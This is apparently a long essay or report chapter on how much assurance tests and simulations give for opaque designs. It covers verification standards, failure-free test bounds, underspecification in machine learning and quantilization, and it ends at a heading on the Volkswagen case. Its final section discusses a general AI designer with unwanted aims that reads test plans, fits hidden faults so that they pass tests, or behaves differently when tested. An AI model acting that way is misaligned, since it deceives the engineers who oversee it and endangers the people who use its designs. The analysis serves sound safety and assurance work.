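Regulators accept simulation in place of some tests, a practice known in aviation as certification by analysis. The American rules for large passenger aircraft let a manufacturer show by analysis alone that a structure is strong enough, but only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer must run load tests. A conventional wing rib may qualify because the method has worked for earlier ribs, but an optimized part with an unfamiliar branching shape is less likely to, even if the same software analyses both.

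NASA issued its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. The standard requires engineers to tell decision-makers how credible a result is, taking into account how well measurements support the model, where the input data came from, and how uncertain the result is. It does not set a single pass mark for a simulator.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards for the comparison itself. In its standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer, V&V 20, the comparison error E is the simulated value minus the measured one. The uncertainty of the comparison combines three sources:

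u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Let E be the simulated value minus the measured value, and let u be the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The error in the model itself probably lies between E − u and E + u. Suppose a simulator predicts a temperature of 103 °C, a test gives 100 °C, and the three uncertainties are 1, 2 and 2 degrees. Then E and u are both 3 degrees, so the model may be almost exact or may read as much as 6 degrees too high. If u is large, a close match between simulation and test is only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

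For medical devices, ASME's V&V 40 standard bases the amount of evidence a simulation needs on the risk of relying on it. A simulation needs more evidence if the decision depends mainly on it and if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient. A model that helps engineers choose which device to test needs less evidence than one that replaces the test.

A simulator is also validated only for particular quantities. Goddard's simulator predicted the natural frequencies of the EXCITE brackets well, but not their strengths. That record gives engineers some reason to skip a vibration test on a similar bracket, but no reason to skip a strength test. For optimized designs, the most useful new measurements are of objects the search itself produced, including some from its final rounds, when a design is most likely to have won because the simulator overestimated its performance.

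## How much assurance failure-free tests give

If engineers test an opaque design many times and never see it fail, they can use the number of tests to put an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail, even if they know nothing else about it. The calculation is the same whether a person, an evolutionary algorithm or a language model produced the design.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

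Let p be the probability that the object fails any one test. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten tests without a failure give an upper limit of 26%, a hundred give 3% and a thousand give 0.3%. An object with a p above the limit would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series. This does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

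For machines that run continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests.

| Failure rate to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit | Time on 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

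The last row corresponds to a real requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites one catastrophic failure per billion hours as the figure most often quoted for civil airliners, although the formal rule left out software faults. A system that just meets this figure has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is not excessive.

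Testing many copies at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the total hours of testing required. It works well for design faults that any copy could encounter at any moment, but badly for faults that develop slowly. Running 10,000 copies for 18 minutes each adds up to 3,000 hours, but no crack, worn bearing or gradually filling memory would show up in 18 minutes. If all the copies run in one laboratory under the same conditions, the engineers may also be repeating a single experiment 10,000 times.

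Butler and Finelli (1993) note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer system. They also considered speeding up the tests, which helps if a system spends most of its time waiting for inputs. If the required failure probability is one in a billion per ten-hour mission and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a day would take an average of 1.3 years to show its first failure. A flight control system handles at least ten inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip, and its first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear. Checking whether each output is correct may take longer still.

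Engineers normally fix the faults they find, so a program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures appear first, leaving those that cause failures less often. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

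IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also warns that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, she should put the probability that the next t hours will also be clean at

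t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. The chance is as high as 95% only for the next 53 hours. Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test record.

One possible source of assurance is the record of the method that produced the design. If ten designs from one method have all met a requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the eleventh will too. That leaves a one in twelve chance that it won't, even if all eleven designs are similar enough to compare. If the requirement is at most one failure in a billion hours, nobody will know for a long time whether the first ten designs met it.

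*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a more careful way to use earlier evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates before the tests begin. Engineers can seldom justify one, so in the conservative method they make a weaker statement, such as that they are 90% confident the failure rate is no more than a tenth of the permitted one. They then use whichever prior distribution fits that statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

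Let r be the permitted rate, and let θ be the engineers' confidence that the true rate is no higher than some lower rate ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest just above r. After n clean hours, the odds that the design is acceptable are

θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n(r − ε))

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and engineers who start at 90% already have odds of 9 to 1. If ε is a tenth of r, they need 0.83/r failure-free hours instead of 3/r. When r is one failure in a billion hours, this reduces the testing time on one unit from 342,000 years to about 95,000. Engineers who start at only 50% need 3.3/r hours, slightly more than the ordinary bound requires, because the method assumes the worst case for the other 50%.

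*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this approach could make the testing of self-driving cars feasible if confidence in them is already fairly high. In the example above, most of the final confidence comes from the starting belief, so the argument depends on the grounds for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini list some of engineers' traditional grounds, including that a design is simple or makes only small changes to a trusted one. An opaque design from an unrestricted search may be neither simple nor close to anything in service. A proof that covers every input would provide better grounds.

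### Redundancy

Engineers can avoid testing one program to an extreme level by having three separately written programs vote on each output. The system then fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each program fails once in a million runs, a rate testers could demonstrate in about 35 days at one run a second. If the programs fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or once in about 93 million hours.

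The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure in any given hour at anywhere from zero to about 1%. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent failures would. Littlewood and Strigini attribute such results partly to the inputs, because an input that is hard for one programming team is probably hard for the others. They still find that using different versions improves reliability, though by less than multiplying the failure probabilities would imply.

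Testing cannot show that two versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. If they fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even though the system may be a thousand times less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently.

Even very different designs can share a weakness, as the evolved and conventional ST5 antennas did near the zenith. Two designs from the same generator, scored by the same simulator, are likely to share more weaknesses.

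### Evidence from use

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars, starting from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

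A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and showing that it is safer than human drivers then takes far more miles. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million figure without the normal distribution, so the objection does not affect it. The objection also makes little difference at 5 billion miles, where the fleet would have had about 43 deaths.

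The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the RAND minimum. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

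This is strong evidence that the cars have been safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate, but most of it came only after Waymo had put the cars into service. The company bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence from several kinds of tests, and uses the crash record to check that argument afterwards.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as the failure-free record grows. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of the risk. If each stage adds 10% to the hours already completed, an observer with no prior opinion should expect a 9% chance of failure in the next stage, and a 50% chance of at least one failure before the total doubles. Staging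 limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices it, but doesn't rule out the fault. It also gives no early warning if something, such as a particular date, triggers the fault in every copy at once.

### When the bound does not hold

The 3/n bound applies only if the tests match the operational profile, which is the range of conditions met in use and how often each occurs. Suppose engineers run 3,000 tests without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure probability. If only three of those tests were in freezing weather, the failure probability in the cold could be as high as 63%. If customers use the product in freezing weather a tenth of the time, the overall failure rate in use could then be about 6%.

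Waymo's record has the same limitation. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways and covers cities with little snow. A low crash rate in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that the cars would be safe on a snowy freeway.

The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) model the chance of failing a test as depending on whether the previous one failed, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. If λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure, the upper limit becomes roughly 3/(n(1 − λ)). When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so 10,000 clean tests give only as much assurance as 1,000 independent ones. Such correlation can easily arise when successive tests differ only slightly, as when a car drives round the same block all day.

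The design must stay the same throughout the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, so in the strictest reading every change resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them up would leave too few for each. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites methods for carrying confidence over from one version to the next on the assumption that the change was an improvement. That assumption is plausible if an engineer has replaced one part and knows what it does, but hard to defend if a new search has produced a different shape, as happened when NASA changed the ST5 orbit. The chamber tests of the original four-armed antenna provided no evidence about the single-armed one that the new search produced.

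The bound also holds only if engineers did not use the same tests to choose the design, because the selection effect applies to tests as well as to simulators. If a generator produces 1,000 candidates that each fail 5% of the time, about six will pass all 100 tests by luck, and the bound would wrongly put their failure probability below 3%. The danger is greater if the designer knows the tests in advance.

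### Smooth and discontinuous behavior

The 3/n bound uses only the number of tests, but engineers often know how quickly an object's response can change as conditions change. If the response changes by at most L per unit of some condition, and the object passes a test with a margin of m, it will also pass at every value of that condition within m/L of the tested value.

Suppose an antenna's gain changes by at most 0.2 decibels per degree, and engineers measure it every 5 degrees from 40 to 80 degrees off the zenith. Every direction in that arc is within 2.5 degrees of a measurement, so its gain is within half a decibel of a reading. If all nine readings exceed the requirement by more than half a decibel, the gain is sufficient everywhere along the arc. The exact calculation that 3/n approximates would still allow a failure probability of 28% after nine failure-free tests. The antenna's size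 and the wavelength limit how fast the gain can change. Engineers need closer measurements where the gain falls steeply, as it did near the zenith on the first ST5 antenna.

Over much of a bracket's range, until the metal yields or a strut buckles, the stress rises in proportion to the load, and the stresses from separate loads add up. Engineers can therefore apply a load along each of the three axes in turn, measure the strain at a given point, and predict the strain there for a load in any direction. They can also test the bracket well beyond its service load to gain confidence about smaller loads.

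Buckling is abrupt, fatigue builds up over time, and a printed bracket may contain a flaw that the previous copy did not. To account for differences between copies, engineers have to rely on how many copies pass a test. If 30 brackets pass a proof test, up to about 10% of all copies could still be defective.

A chip has both smooth and discontinuous behavior. The time a signal takes to cross it varies fairly gradually with temperature and voltage, so engineers can infer much about the conditions in between from tests at the extremes. But in the chip's logic, changing one input bit can change every output bit. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. If the adder gives a wrong answer for just one pair, testing neighbouring pairs won't reveal it. Random tests can still show that such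 errors are rare among random inputs, but a customer's software might use the faulty pair every day.

Tests therefore reveal more about a layout from AlphaChip, whose choices mainly affect delays, than about a circuit whose logic a generator has rewritten.

Tests reveal least about a program with memory, because its response can depend on everything it has received so far. A program that reads one byte at a time has only 256 possible first inputs, but more than 10^24 possible ten-byte sequences. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress is too high. Engineers therefore can't overload software to show that it has a safety margin, as they can by loading a bracket to twice its service load.

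Engineers can still generalize from a few tests of software if they can read the code and see, for example, that it applies the same simple formula to every input in a range. This requires knowledge of that particular design, whereas general physics is enough for the antenna and for much of the bracket's behavior. Opacity therefore reduces assurance more for software and digital logic than for a bent-wire antenna.

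## Properties that the acceptance criteria leave free

A design's free properties are those that the acceptance criteria neither require nor forbid, so the design can pass every test whatever they turn out to be. If an engineer specifies only a pump's flow, pressure and weight, the free properties include whether a mechanic can reach the seals, whether more than one company makes the bearings, how fast the plastic ages, how much radio noise the motor emits, what happens if the pump runs dry, and whether the control chip contains circuits it never uses. The first ST5 antenna's lack of gain at the zenith was a free property until NASA changed the orbit and added a requirement for that direction.

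### The number of designs that pass

Many different designs usually meet the same criteria. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random in 22 computer programs, then ran each altered program through the original's tests. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed, and the rate was at least 21.2% for each original program. A program of 1,000 statements has about half a million possible swaps of two statements. If swaps pass at the average rate, about 184,000 programs that differ from the original by one swap pass the same tests.

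Many of these variants are correct. Schulte and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a program to return the smallest of three numbers in a list. One program compares the numbers, and another sorts the list and returns its first entry. Both meet the specification, but they can give different answers for a list of four numbers, and the sorting program also leaves the list in a new order. Some variants are better than the original. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 passing variants of each. For eight of the programs, at least one variant lacked the planted bug.

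If 2^k designs pass and the criteria don't rank them, picking one takes k bits of choice, equivalent to answering k yes-or-no questions, and no acceptance test checks the answers. The largest grid in Princeton's wireless chips allows about 10^188 patterns of metal. Even if only one pattern in 10^100 met a specification, 10^88 would pass, and picking one of them would take about 292 bits. Most of those bits may not matter, because many patterns differ only in a tile that has little effect. A large k therefore doesn't mean that much depends on the choice.

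### Evidence from AI-written software

Acceptance criteria for software often leave security free, because customers describe what a program should do without mentioning attackers. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions covered only what the code should do, but hidden tests checked both whether it worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. For example, a program that imports documents might handle every ordinary archive correctly but let a specially crafted one write files outside the intended folder.

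Six leading AI models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The models did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of their attempts were working and secure, because careful programmers include the necessary checks anyway. For weaknesses that expose data the program should withhold, the figure was 0.7%. The instructions did not specify which data were confidential, so the models would have had to work out how people would use the program.

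Human reviewers notice other properties that automated tests leave free. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code. They would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgments. Some changes were badly written, which makes later repairs harder, and some broke other code. Others didn't fix the original problem, a failure the tests were meant to catch. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

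### One design in a million

Suppose one passing design in a million has a harmful free property, such as a plastic housing that turns brittle after ten years. A search that ignores the property will deliver such a design about once in a million times, but one that favors it may do so every time, even though the tests and their results are the same in both cases.

The engineers can't improve their estimate of how likely a design is to be harmful by running more of these tests. By Bayes' rule, after a design passes, the odds that it is harmful equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by the chance that a harmful design passes and divided by the chance that a harmless one does. Both chances are 1, so the odds don't change. The engineers have to base their estimate on knowledge of the search or on a new test that checks the property.

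Let p be the share of passing designs that have the property, and suppose the search is w times as likely to pick any given harmful design as any given harmless one. The chance that it delivers a harmful design is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

| How strongly the search favors each harmful design (w) | Chance of a harmful design when p is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
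| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.9% |

Picking one design out of a million takes about 20 bits of choice, since 2^20 is roughly a million. A designer with 292 free bits could do this and have 272 left.

A search that favors a rare property must still find a design that has it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a program that draws n candidates and keeps the best can find a rare kind of candidate only if n is large enough. If one candidate in a million has the property, the chance of drawing at least one is 0.1% in 1,000 draws and 95% in three million. A designer who knows what causes the property can produce it without a long search.

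### Accident, side effect and intent

A harmful free property may arise by accident, when the search happens to pick a design that has it without selecting for or against it. How often this happens depends on how common the property is among the passing designs the search tends to reach.

Such a property may instead be a side effect of the objective. A part optimized only for a vertical load, for example, is practically certain to lack sideways bracing, even though nobody wants that weakness. A designer's surroundings can also lead to unwanted weaknesses. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares AI systems that did identical programming tasks inside different projects. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure.

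Intent means that the designer, a person or an AI system, chooses the design because it has the property. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a related distinction between forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimize it. In the mildest form, selection favors designs that scored well because of random errors, as it did with the overrated amplifiers. In the adversarial form, another agent exploits the measure for its own purposes and has a reason to wait until testing is over.

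Engineers can learn something about why a design has a property by repeating the design process. A rare accident is unlikely to recur in a new run. A side effect of the objective should recur with any generator that uses the same objective, and disappear when the engineers change the objective suitably. If one generator keeps producing the property under different objectives while others don't, it is probably biased toward the property. That doesn't prove intent, since a network could have acquired the bias from its training data. Correcting the objective removes a side effect, but an intentional designer could look for another free property that serves the same purpose.

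### Underspecification in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers accept trained networks largely on test results, and have found that these results leave some of the networks' properties free. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples not used in training). The process returns one of these models more or less arbitrarily.

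In one experiment, researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other chance details. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was thus 24 times as large on the pixelated images, which the ordinary test didn't cover, and the networks' ordinary scores gave little indication of which would do better on them.

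The team found the same pattern in networks for medical and language tasks. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Language models that judged almost equally well whether two sentences had similar meanings differed widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these failures from what they call structural ones, which are side effects of the training objective. For example, other researchers had found that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so a network had to use them to get the best possible score. Retraining with another seed won't remove that reliance, whereas the variation between seeds is closer to an accident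 of training.

Later work shows that the problem persists, though not equally everywhere. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models' predictions grew more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' never did. In the most extreme case reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small language model given identical extra training scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that because two runs of the same model can differ significantly, medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence than usual before they conclude that one model beats another.

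Other researchers treat the variety as an opportunity. They call the set of nearly equally good models the Rashomon set, after a term that the statistician Leo Breiman coined. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that models in this set can differ greatly in fairness, complexity and predictions for individual people. Users could therefore choose one with the properties they prefer, instead of taking whichever the training process returns.

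### More criteria and simpler designs

The obvious remedy is to make the free property a criterion. Wu and colleagues repeated their tasks with four of the models after adding a sentence that asked for secure code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models improved by about 16 and 17 points, and the fourth by 1 point. The share of tasks with working code hardly changed. But most tasks still ended without code that was both working and secure, so the engineers would also need a test for each kind of weakness.

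Clinicians can supply criteria that a model could fail while still fitting the data. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers required a prostate-cancer model to meet doctors' expectations. This works only for expectations that someone can put into words.

If half of the designs that pass the existing criteria fail a new yes-or-no criterion, adding it removes only one bit of free choice. No realistic list of criteria would remove 292 bits, but the list only needs to cover the properties that matter. Each criterion takes time to write and test, may rule out good designs, and adds another measure that the search can exploit.

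Engineers can reduce the free choice more drastically by requiring simple designs. Fewer than 2^(L+1) designs have a description of L bits or less, so a designer limited to 100 bits for the whole design has at most about 101 bits of choice. Simple designs may perform worse, though research on prediction models suggests that the loss is often small. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones, and proves this under certain assumptions. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noisy data tend to make the set large. The same may not hold for antennas or brackets, although the Ames group did meet the revised ST5 requirements after giving up branching wires.

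A simpler design can be less safe. A single vertical bar, for example, is simpler than a braced pair but falls over more easily. Requiring simplicity helps mainly because people can examine a simple design more thoroughly and designers have fewer ways to add something harmful.

### Unexplained parts and innocuity

A stricter rule would forbid any part that nobody can trace to a requirement. This would remove idle circuits and leftover code, but it would also rule out some of the designs that make automated search attractive, such as Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on seemingly unconnected cells. The rule also would not catch a harmful property of a necessary part, such as the brittleness of the plastic in the pump's housing.

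Aviation specialists have proposed a more lenient rule as one of three Overarching Properties, which are meant to be sufficient grounds for approving a product for use on an aircraft. They grew out of a workshop that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored in 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them as follows:

- Intent: the written record of what the product should do correctly and completely reflects what the people with a stake in it need, including what safety and the law require.
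- Correctness: the product does what the record requires under foreseeable operating conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the record doesn't require has "no unacceptable impact".

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, the study in which engineers identify possible failures and show that the product meets its safety objectives. Holloway gives two reasons for allowing extra parts. Manufacturers often reuse existing components that do more than the new product needs, and development decisions add requirements that nobody asked for at the start.

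Ordinary testing reveals an extra circuit only if it causes a failure, whereas a claim of innocuity puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who must give grounds for believing that the circuit won't compromise safety. This is difficult even to begin for an opaque design, because the applicant must first work out which parts are needed to meet the requirements. The applicant must then argue that the remaining parts will do no unacceptable harm, which a finite set of tests rarely establishes.

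The rule applies to parts, so it doesn't cover every free property. The brittle housing belongs under Intent instead. The record should include a requirement about aging if the safety assessment identified it as a hazard, but the housing could pass if nobody thought of it.

Engineers have tried the Overarching Properties on several AI systems. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied them to a network that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's computers, starting with LED lights. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. This exercise exposed several weaknesses in the argument for relying on the network. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, describe a network that monitors the health of a backup battery. Its developers established Innocuity but couldn't fully establish Intent or Correctness, because they couldn't show that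 their data were representative. An applicant may therefore be able to show that a product is harmless without showing that it works. The properties are not official guidance, and their users are still working out what evidence is enough.

### Independent generators

Engineers can also commission designs from several generators. Suppose one of five generators always produces designs with a harmful free property and the others almost never do. If the engineers choose one of the five passing designs at random, the chance of harm is about 20%. This greatly reduces the risk for anyone who would otherwise have used the bad generator, but the risk is still far higher than one in a million.

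Comparing designs that pass is more useful. If two of them behave differently at some temperature or need different spare parts, the engineers have found a property that the criteria leave free. They can then decide whether it matters and add a criterion if it does. The comparison reveals only measurable properties that differ between the designs.

The six models that Wu and colleagues tested had different weaknesses. For 44.0% of the tasks, at least one model produced code that worked and was secure, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. A user would still need a security test or a good reviewer to identify the secure version, and for the other 56% of tasks there was no such version to find. Using several generators also requires producing and checking several complete designs.

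### Random choice among good designs

The last remedy limits how strongly anyone can select for a harmful property, even one nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization, proposed a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of some base distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring option. For designs, the base distribution consists of the candidates an independent source would produce and the probability of each.

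Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces design a, and let q be the fraction that the engineers keep, such as 0.01 for the best 1%. They rank the candidates by score, keep the top fraction q of the probability, and draw from it at random. A design in the kept part now has probability D(a)/q, and a design outside it has probability zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the resulting bound:

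Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks design a. Adding up these probabilities over all designs that share a property, such as being harmful, gives the same kind of limit. If a share p of the source's designs have the property, the chance of picking one of them is at most p/q. Sampling from the best 1% (q = 0.01) therefore makes a property at most a hundred times more common, for example raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The increase reaches this maximum when every design with the property scores in the top 1%.

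The bound holds whatever score the engineers use. They could even let an AI system they don't trust rank the candidates, as long as it neither produces them nor influences the draw. Taking the best of 100 independent candidates has the same hundredfold limit, because a harmful design can win only if at least one of the 100 is harmful. Taking the best of a million raises the limit to a millionfold, which is too high to offer any protection.

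The engineers give up some performance in return. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million averages 4.9. Part of that difference would have been simulator error rather than real performance.

Experiments give the method moderate support. Carey tested it in three computer games with deliberately flawed scores, using records of human play as the base. Quantilizers did better by the true measure than programs that maximized the flawed score. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of the human players in only one game, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar idea on AI models that control robots, choosing actions at random but giving higher-scoring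 ones a greater chance. It reports a modest benefit, and making the choice too random lost most of the gain from using scores.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable base distribution. Random patterns of metal tiles would be independent of any designer's aims, but even the best 1% of them would probably fail the specification. Human designs are better, but there may be too few of them. An older search program whose code engineers can read could also serve, but it may produce harmful side effects too. If it leaves out sideways bracing in every design, p is already 1 and the bound is useless.

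The limit also applies to each design separately, so a company that makes 10,000 different designs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, has a 63% chance of releasing at least one harmful design.

Random choice from the designer's own list doesn't have this guarantee. An AI system that favors a harmful property could supply 100 excellent candidates that all have it, so any random draw would give the engineers a harmful design. The hundredfold limit would still apply to the system's own distribution, but the engineers would have no reason to believe the property was rare there.

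## What changes when the designer is a general AI system

The evolutionary algorithm that produced the ST5 antenna received only a score for each bent wire. It had no information about NASA's test chamber, so it could not have favored an antenna that would do well there and badly in orbit. A general AI agent, a language model that can read documents, write code and run programs over many steps, may have detailed information about how engineers will test its designs. The table compares three kinds of designer on this and three other points that affect how much a passed test shows.

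| | Evolutionary search (ST5 antenna) | Specialized network (AlphaChip) | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the tests | Only the scores it receives | Only the rewards or examples in its training | Possibly standards, test plans and test code |
| Aims beyond the score | None, as its code shows | Biases from training, but no known aims | Possible, and hard to rule out |
| Designs likely to share its faults | Those made with the same score and simulator | Those made by the same network | Those made by the same model, and often by rival models |
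| Writes the tests | No | No | Yes, if engineers let it |

An evolutionary search or a specialized network can exploit a weak test only by trial and error, and only if the test is part of its score or training. An agent may find the weakness by reading, because many test standards are public and a company may keep its test plan in the same folder as the specification.

An aim beyond the score is a consistent tendency to choose designs for an effect that the engineers didn't ask for. Anyone can read an evolutionary algorithm's selection rules and confirm that they contain no such aim. AlphaChip's network is opaque, but its training covered only the arrangement of components, so it has no information about who will use a chip or why. A general model has learned from text about almost every subject, including how people deceive each other, and from training that rewards it for reaching goals.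 Nobody can read its network well enough to rule out an unwanted aim, so engineers can't assume that today's models have none, though this isn't evidence that they do.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 1% of the designs a company receives are dangerous, and its tests catch 99% of those and pass every safe design. Out of a million designs, 10,000 are dangerous. About 100 of them pass, along with 990,000 safe ones, so a design that passes has about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. If the designer can make every dangerous design pass, all 10,000 get through, and a design that passes has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the same as before testing.

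In general, if p is the share of dangerous designs and b is the chance that a dangerous design passes, the chance that a passing design is dangerous is

pb / (pb + 1 − p)

With p at 1%, the result is about 0.1% when b is 10%, and 0.5% when b is 50%.

The company can't tell from its pass rate whether its tests work. About 99% of designs pass when the tests work and 100% pass when they don't, and the higher rate could look like an improvement in quality. Engineers can estimate b by planting known faults and counting how many the tests catch, but the estimate applies only to similar faults, so it is a poor guide to faults that a designer has fitted to the tests.

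Even a small share of deliberate faults matters. Suppose about 10,000 of a million designs are dangerous, and the tests catch 99% of accidental faults. If the designer deliberately makes 1,000 of the dangerous designs pass, those get through along with about 90 of the 9,000 with accidental faults, so a passing design has a 0.11% chance of being dangerous. A second, independent round of equally good tests would leave about one of the accidental faults but all 1,000 deliberate ones.

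A dangerous design can also pass tests meant to catch the danger, unlike the brittle pump housing, which passed because nobody tested it for brittleness. The fault may appear only under conditions the tests don't cover, or the product may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The Volkswagen emissions case

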